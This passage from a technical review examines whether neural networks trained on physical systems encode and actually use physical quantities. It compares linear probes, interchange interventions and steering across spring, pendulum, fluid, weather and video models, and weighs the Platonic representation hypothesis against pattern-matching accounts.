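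The four-unit layer reproduces the whole pattern with untrained hidden units. The edit does not change the predicted next state, while a linear head for energy has a τ of √0.88, or about 0.94. A high τ for a head therefore confirms only that the quantity is decodable, which the probe had already shown.

The head's τ also varies for reasons unrelated to the objective. The particle attracted to a centre and the Kepler orbit follow the same inverse-square law, but τ for angular momentum is 1.00 in one and 0.35 in the other. For the pendulum's energy, a more conservative calculation gives a τ of 0.17 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.28) instead of 0.97. The next-state result is −0.01 by either method.

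#### The wave networks

For the wave, Liao and Cao did train separate networks on different targets. The probe's R² for energy was 0.13 on the network trained to predict the next state and 0.99 on the network trained to predict the energy.

These figures conflict with the table, which gives a single R² of 0.99 for the wave's energy next to a τ of 0.00 for the next state. Most likely, the 0.99 comes from the network trained on energy and the 0.00 from the network trained on the next state. If so, the wave isn't an example of a network ignoring an energy that a linear probe can read, because its next-state network hardly encoded the energy linearly.

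The wave networks are still evidence that the objective affects whether the energy is readable at all. Liao and Cao say elsewhere that the objective changes only the use of a quantity and not its readability, but that isn't true of these networks. It is also unsurprising that a network trained to output the energy encodes it.

#### Momentum and an impossible correlation

The value of −1.02 for the two masses can't be a correlation, since correlations lie between −1 and 1. It may be a slope. Liao and Cao give −0.69 for the same case elsewhere. The negative sign is also puzzling, because total momentum here is the sum of the velocities and the network outputs velocities, so copying in a higher momentum should raise the output.

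Liao and Cao treat momentum as a confounded case because it is a weighted sum of the network's outputs. Changing the encoded momentum also changes the encoded velocities, which the network needs for its prediction, so the edit can't show whether the network uses the total momentum or only the separate velocities.

They then replaced the next-state output with a head trained to give asinh(P), where P is the momentum and asinh is an increasing function that compresses large values. This changed τ from −1.02 to 0.60. They conclude that the algebraic relation between a quantity and the output determines whether the network uses the quantity. But they also replaced the network's own prediction with a head fitted to a function of P, and such a head should respond positively to P in any case. A head trained to give P itself would be a better comparison. If its τ were also positive, the nonlinear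 function could not be the reason for the change.

### A pretrained fluid model

Liao and Cao repeated the test on Poseidon-B, a 158-million-parameter network that other researchers had trained to predict fluid flows. A probe for kinetic energy at the network's bottleneck had an R² of 0.92. The model's own prediction had a τ of 0.06, compared with 0.85 for a head trained on the same frozen activations.

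In a further test, they compared kinetic energy with the total horizontal velocity, which is the sum of one of the predicted fields.

| Layer | Quantity | R² of probe | Slope of output change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | Kinetic energy | 0.85 | 0.003 |
| | Total horizontal velocity | 0.998 | −0.001 |
| Near the output | Kinetic energy | 0.94 | 0.0002 |
| | Total horizontal velocity | 1.00 | 0.158 |

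Editing the total horizontal velocity near the output had about seven times the effect of editing a random direction. At the bottleneck, the same edit had almost no effect, although every predicted flow has a total horizontal velocity, which the model must get from somewhere.

Liao and Cao attribute this to the many nonlinear layers between the bottleneck and the output. The information may instead bypass the bottleneck, because Poseidon-B is a U-Net, which has direct connections from early layers to late ones. In either case, the edit at the bottleneck failed to detect a quantity that the prediction depends on, so the similar result for kinetic energy there is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

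### Twelve networks with equal probe scores

In Liao and Cao's most practical experiment, all twelve networks had a perfect probe score, but only six generalised. Those six had an accuracy of 1.00 on out-of-distribution data, while the other six, which relied on a shortcut in the training task, had an accuracy of 0.14.

Liao and Cao measured how much each network uses the quantity with interchange interventions. This measure averaged 0.66 in the networks that generalised and −0.13 in the others, and its correlation with out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.97.

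Twelve networks in two clearly separated groups amount to little more than one comparison, since any measure that differs between the groups will correlate highly with accuracy. The result shows that an intervention can detect a difference that matters and that a probe misses completely, but not that the measure could rank networks by how much they rely on a shortcut.

### How an edit can miss a quantity that the network uses

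An interchange along one direction changes only the activation's component along that direction. Suppose one unit holds the energy E and another holds E + b, where b is a small independent disturbance. The best linear probe for energy puts all its weight on the first unit. If the next layer takes input only from the second, the interchange completely changes the probe's reading but leaves the network's output unchanged, even though the network uses the energy.

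In Liao and Cao's pendulum heads, which use the energy by design, τ fell from 0.70 to 0.19 as the hidden layer grew from 16 units to 64, while R² stayed at 0.98. They attribute the fall to redundant copies of the energy in wider layers, and estimate that the rest of the network undid between 76% and 99.9% of an edit's effect within one step. A low τ in a wide network can therefore mean that the edit reached only some of the copies.

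Testing a method on a quantity that the network must use shows whether the method can detect use. Liu and Chen (2026) did this with velocity in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*. Their recurrent network predicts the motion of two colliding discs and has a hidden state of 192 numbers. They recorded how the hidden state changed when one disc's velocity changed, and used uncentred principal-component analysis to find the main directions of change. They then edited a hidden state once along these directions and let the network predict 12 steps without further input.

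Editing velocity along four directions made the network follow the intended new path. The edit met the criteria in two of three newly trained networks, while random edits of the same size failed in all three. One or two directions weren't enough, but this doesn't show that a single velocity needs several directions. The same directions had to cover two discs with two velocity components each, so four would be expected if each component had its own direction. Similar edits to position failed the controls because edits that should not have worked had comparable effects.

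The effect of an edit can also move to other directions. A follow-up paper, *Compact but Moving* (Chen and Liu, 2026), tracked the change in the hidden state after the edit. After one step, only 0.8% to 13.7% of the change's squared size still lay along the original four directions. Chen and Liu then calculated where the network's dynamics would carry those directions, and the new set contained 87% to 97% of the change. The edit would seem to have almost vanished to anyone measuring only the original directions, but it still influenced the prediction.

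#### Activations that never occur naturally

An edit can also produce an activation that no real input would. In the four-unit example, the edited activation was (1.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), but the first two units are max(0, x) and max(0, −x), which can't both be positive.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this problem is general. Suppose a layer's natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is r√2 from the origin. They prove that exchanging coordinates between natural activations eventually produces a point outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinates. In language models, three common editing methods produced activations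 that differed measurably from natural ones.

Such a departure is harmless if later layers ignore it, as in the four-unit example. But it can activate parts of the network that stay inactive on natural inputs. The output may then change as expected but for the wrong reason, or change in a way the researcher isn't measuring. Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by fitting the edit with a penalty that keeps edited activations closer to natural ones.

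*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026, not the researchers with the same surnames above) planted hidden pathways in four language models to test whether researchers can recognise a misleadingly successful edit. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved normally until an edit activated one. Switching the pathways off showed which successful edits had depended on them.

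The distance between an edited activation and the nearest natural ones did not identify these edits. On a task about gendered pronouns, it did worse than guessing in every model. Edits optimised to produce the expected answer were especially likely to exploit the planted pathways. When the pathways pushed individual units outside their normal range, they accounted for 81% to 100% of the optimised edits' successes on the pronoun task.

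In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on units outside their normal range. This suggests the problem may be rare in practice, but the check often misses pathways in which every unit stays within its range. Liao and Cao take the direction of their edits from a probe and don't optimise it to change the output, so their edits are less prone to the problem.

### Steering physics models

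Steering adds a chosen direction to a network's activations instead of copying a value from another state. It can change the output dramatically without showing that the network normally relies on that direction.

In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) steered VideoMAE along the direction of a probe that separates physically possible from impossible videos with 70% accuracy. After the edit, the probe classified every video as impossible, or every video as possible if the sign was reversed. Alam concludes that the model's physical reasoning can be steered.

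But the same probe scored the result. Adding α times its direction to every patch of the video raises its score by α‖w‖, so a large enough α must change every rating. Liao and Cao's heads have the same circularity. Alam also found that edits after layer 5 had no effect, and took this to mean that the physics is represented in the earlier layers. But the probe reads layer 5, so edits to later layers cannot affect its score. A test on the pixels that VideoMAE reconstructs would avoid both problems.

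Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, looked at a network's actual predictions. They used Walrus, a large transformer trained on simulations of many physical systems to predict the next state. For a feature such as vortices, they averaged the activations for flows with and without it and took the difference:

Δ = ⟨h⟩ with vortices − ⟨h⟩ without vortices

They added a multiple of Δ to the last block before the decoder at every step of a simulation. Adding it to a smooth shear flow produced vortices, and subtracting it from a flow with vortices removed them. Directions calculated the same way made the boundary between two fluids more or less diffuse, or made a vortex form earlier or later.

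The direction for vortices also affected other systems. It strengthened convection in a heated fluid and produced more rotation where shock waves met in a gas. In a simulated chemical reaction, which has no fluid vortices, it turned moving spots into spirals. Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus has learned an abstract representation of rotation.

A simpler explanation for some of this is that the full Δ has separate values for each location, so adding it just before the decoder may draw an average vortex in its usual place. Averaging Δ over all locations removes this possibility. In the shear flow, the averaged Δ produced a smaller, less well-formed vortex even with stronger steering. But it worked better than the full Δ in other systems, which is evidence for a more general feature.

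Fear and colleagues leave open whether the steered flows obey the laws of physics or only look more like the target. In one shear flow, subtracting the full direction inverted the pressure field, although weaker rotation should have flattened it. Forcing vortices into flows that were far from forming them distorted the velocity and pressure. They present images of the flows as evidence but do not compare the results with those from random directions of the same size.

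The experiments show that Walrus's output responds to these directions. To test whether Walrus uses them in ordinary predictions, a researcher could copy the component along Δ from one natural flow to another and check whether the predicted rotation shifts toward that of the first flow.

#### Sparse features in Walrus

*Sparse Probes, Murky Physics* found less orderly results using features learned from Walrus itself. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer and obtained more than 20,000 features. They chose which ones to examine using enstrophy, a measure of the total squared rotation in a flow.

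Some features played similar roles in shear flows with different parameters, but only intermittently, and they didn't correspond cleanly to the components physicists usually divide a flow into. Walrus also made systematic errors, such as predicting structures that were too diffuse or too localised. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald connect some of these errors to changes in which features were active, but this doesn't establish that the features cause the errors.

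The two Walrus studies are compatible. Subtracting one average from another always gives a direction, whether or not the network has a separate feature for the difference. A sparse autoencoder doesn't start from a physical concept, but its features depend on its own training and on the chosen layer, so a poor match between those features and physics may be partly due to the method.

### Editing a weather model

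Stronger evidence that a network uses physical features comes from GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model. *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (Gu and Last, 2026) edited sparse-autoencoder features and compared the effects on the forecast with those of matched controls.

One feature was active where the air was rising strongly, as it does in convection, and another where it was rotating near the ground. For seven tropical cyclones, Gu and Last lowered each feature near the storm to its normal level for days without storms, every six hours of a four-day forecast. A storm's central pressure falls as it intensifies. Lowering the convection feature reduced the predicted fall by a median of 2.5 hectopascals, and lowering the rotation feature by 3.0. Doing the same to unrelated features that were active about as often had a median effect of less than 0.1 hectopascals.

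These edits changed the model's forecast, and the controls rule out the possibility that editing any equally active feature would do the same. The feature labels are less certain because Gu and Last chose them from statistical associations with the weather, so the "convection" feature might respond to some other property of storms.

They also amplified the features, because GraphCast tends to underestimate how much storms intensify. With the best amplification for each storm, the convection feature cut the median pressure error by 51%, but finding that amplification required knowing the correct answer. When they chose each storm's amplification using the other six storms, the error was 7.4 hectopascals, compared with 6.4 for the unmodified forecast. The rotation feature gave an error of 2.5 hectopascals, and a simple statistical correction that left the network unedited gave 2.3.

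The largest effect on the global forecast came from a feature with no recognisable physical meaning. It was active at the same points on GraphCast's grid even when Gu and Last rotated the weather around the globe. Removing it raised the two-day forecast error in a standard measure of the atmosphere's pressure pattern by 19%. Other features of this kind mattered less. A network can therefore depend on features that correspond to no recognisable physical quantity.

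### Measuring reliance without an edit

*PiCo* (She, Blake and colleagues, 2026) aims to show which physical concepts matter in the predictions of Earth-observation models, which turn satellite images into lists of numbers for use in other tasks. The researchers simulated 21,000 satellite images of forests with known values for seven concepts, such as leaf water content and tree height, and fitted a linear probe for each concept. They then projected the activations for real images onto the seven probe directions.

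To measure how much each concept matters, they trained a new classifier to identify forest types or tree species from the seven projections alone. They then calculated each concept's Shapley value, which is the average change in the predicted probability when the classifier receives that concept's value in addition to various combinations of the others.

The new classifier kept 93% to 94% of the original accuracy for forest types and 70% to 83% for species. Water content mattered most for telling oak from beech with the OlmoEarth model, while chlorophyll mattered most with the Prithvi model. The researchers conclude that the models rely on different concepts.

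However, the Shapley values describe the new classifier, which can use only the seven numbers it receives. The classifier that works from the full activations may separate oak from beech in another way, especially since the projection loses up to 30% of its accuracy. Seven random directions might also retain much of the accuracy, and testing them would show how much the physical concepts contribute. To test reliance directly, one could change a concept's component in the full activations and check whether the original classifier's answer changes.

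Field measurements did support one of PiCo's predictions. Models given only red, green and blue light encoded leaf dry matter poorly, so She and colleagues expected them to have trouble telling dry vegetation from bare ground. To test this, the researchers replaced the other wavelengths with average values in two models. R² fell by 19% to 21% for dry vegetation and bare ground, but by only 6% to 11% for green vegetation. This fits the prediction, although the replacement removed all the information in those wavelengths, not just information about dry matter.

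The projections can also mislead, because the direction labelled "leaf area" may partly track infrared brightness. Spruce forests typically have more leaf area than pine forests, yet spruce had the lowest leaf-area projection of all the conifers in both models. Spruce also reflected the least near-infrared light, 17.9% compared with 23.3% for pine. In the simulated forests, more leaves meant more reflected infrared light, but dense spruce crowns shade themselves and look darker. A classifier that relied on this direction would therefore not necessarily be relying on leaf area.

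## Physical understanding or pattern matching: the arguments

Researchers who agree on what a network encodes and uses can still disagree about whether it understands physics, because they mean different things by "understanding".

### Four tests of understanding

The weakest test of physical understanding is whether the network encodes the right variables, which a probe can show. A stricter test is whether it uses those variables to compute its predictions, which requires an intervention to show. Some researchers test only behaviour, checking whether the predictions follow the law in conditions that the training data did not cover. Others require the network to store one compact law and reuse it, rather than several rules that happen to agree.

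A network can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose we take the untrained four-unit layer and set its output weights so that

x′ = cos Δt [max(0, x) − max(0, −x)] + sin Δt [max(0, v) − max(0, −v)]

with a similar formula for v′. The first bracket equals x and the second equals v, so the network follows the exact law of the spring at every amplitude. A probe can read the energy from this layer, but the prediction doesn't use it. Nor does the network store the law once. One weight applies cos Δt to positive positions and another applies it to negative ones, and changing either would give the spring a different law on each side of its centre.

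By contrast, the rule that multiplies the correct rotation by (x² + v²) is compact and uses the energy, but it is right only at amplitude 1.

In the orbit dispute, Internò and colleagues asked what a probe could read, while Vafa and colleagues asked how the network extrapolates. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, consider a law learned if the motion obeys it in unseen cases, "whatever its form inside the model". Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, instead judge by the form inside. On their account, a network that draws a symmetrical picture knows about the symmetry only if it stores the pattern once and uses it for both sides.

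Another standard is whether a model enforces physical laws. The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that video generators capture regularities such as objects falling, but "do not enforce physical laws as hard constraints". Enforcing a law doesn't guarantee correct physics, though, as the energy errors of Hamiltonian networks show.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the broadest argument for structure. They propose that networks trained on different data, with different architectures and objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, meaning the joint distribution of the events that produce the data. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things, which correspond here to images and text.

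Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect networks' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions. If they are right, the choice of loss should matter less as networks grow and learn more tasks. The hypothesis therefore supports the idea that networks learn structure, but not the idea that only some losses make them do so.

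To compare two networks, they find the k nearest neighbours of each input in each network's activations and measure the overlap:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

where N_X(i) and N_Y(i) are the two sets of neighbours of input i, and n is the number of inputs. Among 78 image networks, those that did well on more tasks agreed more with one another. Better language models also agreed more with image networks when the two received matching captions and pictures. But the score for language and images reached only 0.16 out of 1. With 10 neighbours and 1,000 inputs, chance would give about 0.01, so a score of 0.16 would be far above chance even though more than four in five neighbours differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference.

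They also prove convergence for an idealised world of discrete events. The networks in the proof learn which observations tend to occur close together in time. At the lowest loss, the similarity of two observations a and b is

f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability of seeing them close together. If each kind of observation records every event without losing information, these probabilities are the same for pictures and for text, and so are the similarities.

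Real observations lose information. A single photograph of the oscillator shows its position but not its velocity, so there is no reason to expect a network trained on photographs to converge with one trained on both position and velocity. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and add that systems built for a narrow purpose may use shortcuts, or even effective representations "detached from reality". A network that predicts one spring, or a PINN that solves one equation, has a very narrow purpose, so the hypothesis barely applies to it.

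### How much networks really agree

Some of the apparent convergence comes from how similarity is measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that wide layers can look alike by chance. If two layers with d₁ and d₂ units have independent activations, each uncorrelated and with unit variance, the squared covariances between their units, measured on n inputs, still add up to d₁d₂/(n − 1) on average. Deeper networks also tend to score higher by chance, because researchers often compare every pair of layers and report the best match.

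To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one network relative to the other, repeated the whole comparison and counted only similarity above what shuffling produced. The rise in similarity with network size then largely disappeared for CKA and other measures of overall geometry. The networks still matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in the distances between those neighbours.

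You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, reply that this comparison mixes up two differences. The neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. They therefore designed a global measure that ignores exact distances, which links all the inputs into a tree with the smallest possible total length and counts how many links two networks' trees share. After the same correction, this agreement also rose with capability. When they also required the lengths of shared links to match, the rise flattened, both locally and globally.

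Capable networks therefore seem to be more similar in which things they represent as related than in how far apart they place them. If two networks trained with different losses differ in these distances, that is weak evidence that they learned different physics, because capable networks differ in this way anyway.

#### Models of molecules and materials

In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for convergence in the representations of 59 networks, most of them models of molecules, materials or proteins. The better a network predicted the energies of materials, the more its activations resembled those of the best network, UMA Medium. They conclude that such networks learn a common representation of physical reality.

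Shared data could explain part of this trend. UMA Medium was trained on OMat24, the dataset that supplied the test materials. Other networks trained on OMat24 should both predict those materials' energies better and resemble UMA Medium more. Edamadaka and colleagues found that networks with different architectures but the same training data were more alike than networks with the same architecture but different data. However, they also saw the trend within single families of networks as size and accuracy increased, which differences in training data can't fully explain.

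Their results on unfamiliar inputs are a bigger problem for the Platonic reading. On a collection of large molecules unlike most networks' training data, nearly all the networks predicted poorly, yet their activations contained almost the same information. Similarity now depended mainly on architecture. Networks' activations can therefore be similar because they all lack the same information, so similarity alone isn't evidence that they encode the right structure.

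Some versions of the network Orb V3 are trained with a loss that includes a penalty, equigrad, which encourages them to treat rotated structures consistently. Their activations resembled those of networks with built-in rotational symmetry, while the activations of versions without the penalty were less similar. But the penalty may not be the only cause of this difference, because the two kinds of Orb V3 also calculate forces differently. One takes them from the derivative of the energy, and the other predicts them directly.

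#### Other explanations of convergence

Networks trained on photographs and text learn from human records of the world at human scales, and they share training methods and many design features. These common factors could make the networks similar even if no single best description of reality existed. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that some alignment may reflect spurious correlations, and suggests analysing representations through tasks. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks align but considers the Platonic explanation unmotivated.

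Critics can also point out that networks have often recovered known physics with help. SciNet's stored angles could change only by a constant, Wetzel and colleagues supplied the term 1/r, and Greydanus and colleagues built Hamilton's equations into their network. The recovered physics can still be true, since physicists also rely on assumptions about symmetry and simplicity. But these successes can't show that accurate prediction by itself leads to physical laws, because that would require results from networks without such help.

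### Video generators outside their training range

Video generators have few physical assumptions built in. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained them from scratch on videos of simulated balls that moved steadily, collided or fell. The networks received the first three frames and generated the rest. For steady motion within the training range, a 310-million-parameter network had a velocity error of 0.012, close to the 0.010 error from measuring velocity in the true videos. Outside the range, its error was 0.427. More data didn't reliably help. A smaller network had errors outside the range of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 after training on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos.

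Kang and colleagues conclude that the networks copy similar training cases instead of applying a general rule, which they call case-based generalisation. In one test, a network was trained on red balls and blue squares. Given frames of a blue ball, it turned the ball into a square, and it turned a red square into a ball. This happened in all 1,400 test cases. The training data fit both "objects keep their shape" and "blue objects are square", and the network's output matched the second rule. In similar tests, colour took priority over size, size over velocity, and velocity over shape.

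Another test is harder to square with this explanation. The network was trained only on fast balls, moving in both directions. Given a slow ball moving right, it sometimes made the ball reverse direction. But a rightward velocity of 1 is closer to the slowest rightward training velocity, 2.5, than to any leftward one. If the network was copying the most similar training case, similarity must have depended on something other than velocity, perhaps how the frames look.

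The networks also did more than repeat whole training videos. They predicted collisions well for combinations of speeds missing from the middle of the training range, and badly for combinations outside it. In another experiment, each video contained four of eight types of object. Increasing the number of combinations in training from 6 to 60 cut the share of implausible videos for new combinations from 67% to 10%, although the number of training videos also rose tenfold.

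Kang and colleagues say that a network's internal knowledge is inaccessible, so they judge understanding only by predictions in unseen cases. Probes could have helped locate the error. If a probe could still read the slow ball's true speed from later layers, the network had encoded the speed correctly but failed to continue the motion. Otherwise, it may have encoded the speed incorrectly.

#### What newer models do

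Li and colleagues' experiment separates these possibilities by changing the input. They fine-tuned six pretrained video generators on 5,206 videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The loss contained no physics. They then tested whether the generators reproduce a pendulum's period, which grows with the size of the swing:

T = Tₙ(1 + θ₀²/16 + …)

where θ₀ is the largest angle in radians and Tₙ is the period of a very small swing. The period is 7.1% longer at 60° than at 10°. In the training videos, the terms behind this effect accounted for only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement.

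After seeing two seconds of a true swing, five of the six generators reproduced the longer period. From a single frame, only Wan did, and only with three of four random seeds. Hunyuan left the lamp motionless at 60° when given a single frame, but when given two seconds of motion ending in the same position, it continued the swing with a period that grew with amplitude. Li and colleagues conclude that a generator can learn a law but fail to infer the state from an image, or fail to carry the state forward.

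Wan probably wasn't replaying its training videos. When Li and colleagues halved, switched or stopped the shaking partway through unseen cases, the lamp in Wan's videos followed the change accurately in 60 of 63 tests. However, the test of the period was lenient, because a generator passed if its typical result was closer to the true pendulum than to one with a constant period. It therefore needed only slightly more than half the correct lengthening. The generators' original training may also have included swinging objects, although none of them produced a normal swing before fine-tuning.

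These results are compatible with those of Kang and colleagues, who tested speeds well outside the range of a small simulated world. But they show that a generator trained without a physics loss can reproduce a subtle law, and that one failed prediction doesn't show which ability is missing. *Apple-π* (2026) reports a similar weakness in carrying states forward. Video models did worse when the outcome of one law, such as a ball's velocity after a fall, became the starting point for another.

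Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *PhysWeep*, tested whether three open generators produce the physics that a user requests. In CogVideoX, the gravity they measured from a thrown object depended on the random seed that started the generation and didn't change with the gravity in the text prompt. In each usable clip, the object could follow a clean parabola with the wrong gravitational acceleration. Because the measured gravity varied with the seed, the model can't have been using a single default value or copying the nearest familiar one.

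The test involves both physics and following instructions. A generator might produce the right kind of path without connecting the words "on the Moon" to a smaller acceleration. Khanbayov and Kurban also used simple drawings unlike typical training videos. Their results show that these generators don't change the law's constant when asked, which is a different failure from lacking the law's form.

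### Equal outputs from disordered networks

Even perfect predictions don't show whether a network has one compact law. Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and outputs a colour. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained the second by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, using the same architecture with new random weights.

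The two networks produce pictures that look identical, but their hidden layers differ. Because the inputs are pixel positions, each hidden unit's activations also form a picture. In the Picbreeder network, these pictures were symmetrical from the early layers on, and separate units corresponded to features such as the mouth and eyes. In the trained network, they were an irregular patchwork until the output. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network could open the mouth or make the skull wink, while changing one in the trained network distorted the whole picture.

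Kumar and colleagues call the second arrangement a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores one concept in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because changing one feature also disturbs others. They used PCA and changes along random directions in weight space to check whether the disorder depended on which directions in the activations they looked along, and the disorder remained.

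The spring network from the start of this section shows when such a difference matters. Suppose the spring becomes stiffer and we fine-tune the network only on positive positions. The unit max(0, −x) is zero for all of these, so its weights receive no gradient. The network learns the new law for positive positions but keeps the old one for negative positions. A network that stored x in a single linear unit would apply the change to negative positions too. A probe for x would score 1 on both networks, and their predictions before fine-tuning would be identical.

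The skull comparison doesn't show that a particular loss caused the disorder. Picbreeder also changed the structure of its networks as they evolved, often used symmetrical units, and relied on people to select the results. The trained network received the correct colour of every pixel, so using one half of the skull to predict the other had no benefit. It would have helped if some pixels had been held out.

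The evidence for large models is weaker. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three trials but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that its arithmetic depended on the type of object, but the comparison used a single pair of prompts on a model from 2020. The skull example also does not refute the Platonic hypothesis, which concerns networks that learn many tasks. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general problem as representations that are equivalent on observed data but differ under intervention.

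### Whether a law is also a pattern

A physical law is itself a regularity in observations. It differs from a surface pattern mainly in how many conditions it covers and how compactly it does so. Textbooks often treat a pendulum's period as constant, whatever the size of its swing. This is wrong by only 0.2% at an amplitude of 10°, but by about 7% at 60°. A network that learned this rule from small swings would have learned a textbook law, but it would still fail on large swings, as a network that had learned a shortcut would.

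*Reality and Practice* makes a related point about the Platonic hypothesis. The mathematics of Huh and colleagues leads to a statistic that describes which observations occur together. That statistic is a pattern in the data, and calling it a model of underlying reality goes beyond the mathematics. "Understanding or pattern matching" is therefore a poor question unless one specifies a law and the conditions in which the network should obey it.

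The choice of variables causes a further problem when researchers compare losses. Suppose x and v are independent and normally distributed, as before. One network stores x and v. Another stores the energy E together with cos φ and sin φ, where φ is the phase and x = √(2E) cos φ. Both contain the complete state, but linear probes rank them differently:

| Hidden layer stores | R² for energy | R² for position |
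|---|---|---|
| x, v | 0 | 1 |
| E, cos φ, sin φ | 1 | π/4 ≈ 0.79 |

A researcher who probed for energy would say that the second network had learned more physics, while one who probed for position would say that the first had. A difference in probe scores between networks trained with different losses shows which variables are easy to read from each network. It is evidence about understanding only if it also predicts a difference on a measure that wasn't chosen to favor one network, such as accuracy at new amplitudes.

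### What each side predicts when only the loss changes

Three views lead to different expectations about two networks that differ only in their loss and are equally accurate on familiar data. The first is that one of the losses produces physical structure, the second is the Platonic hypothesis, and the third is that both networks match patterns.

| Measurement | One loss produces structure | Networks converge on reality | Both match patterns |
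|---|---|---|---|
| Probes for quantities in neither loss | Better with that loss | Gap shrinks with size and number of tasks | Either may do better |
| Edits to an encoded quantity | Prediction follows the law only with that loss | Increasingly similar effects | Little effect, or correct only near training cases |
| New conditions | Only that network stays accurate | Both improve as tasks become more varied | Both fail, with errors that resemble training cases |

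Probe scores alone can't show which view is right, because either network could score higher even if both only match patterns. Editing the networks' activations and testing them under new conditions are more informative. If only one network stayed accurate on new amplitudes, and editing its encoded state changed its prediction as the physical law requires, the training loss would have made a difference that isn't expected under the pattern-matching view.

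The Platonic hypothesis is harder to test with one pair of small networks, because its supporters can reply that the task was too narrow. A researcher would have to repeat the comparison with larger networks and more tasks to see whether the gap closes. Supporters of the pattern-matching view also need to say in advance how far outside the training range a network must succeed before they would call its rule a law. Otherwise they can describe any success as a broader pattern, and no experiment could count against their view.
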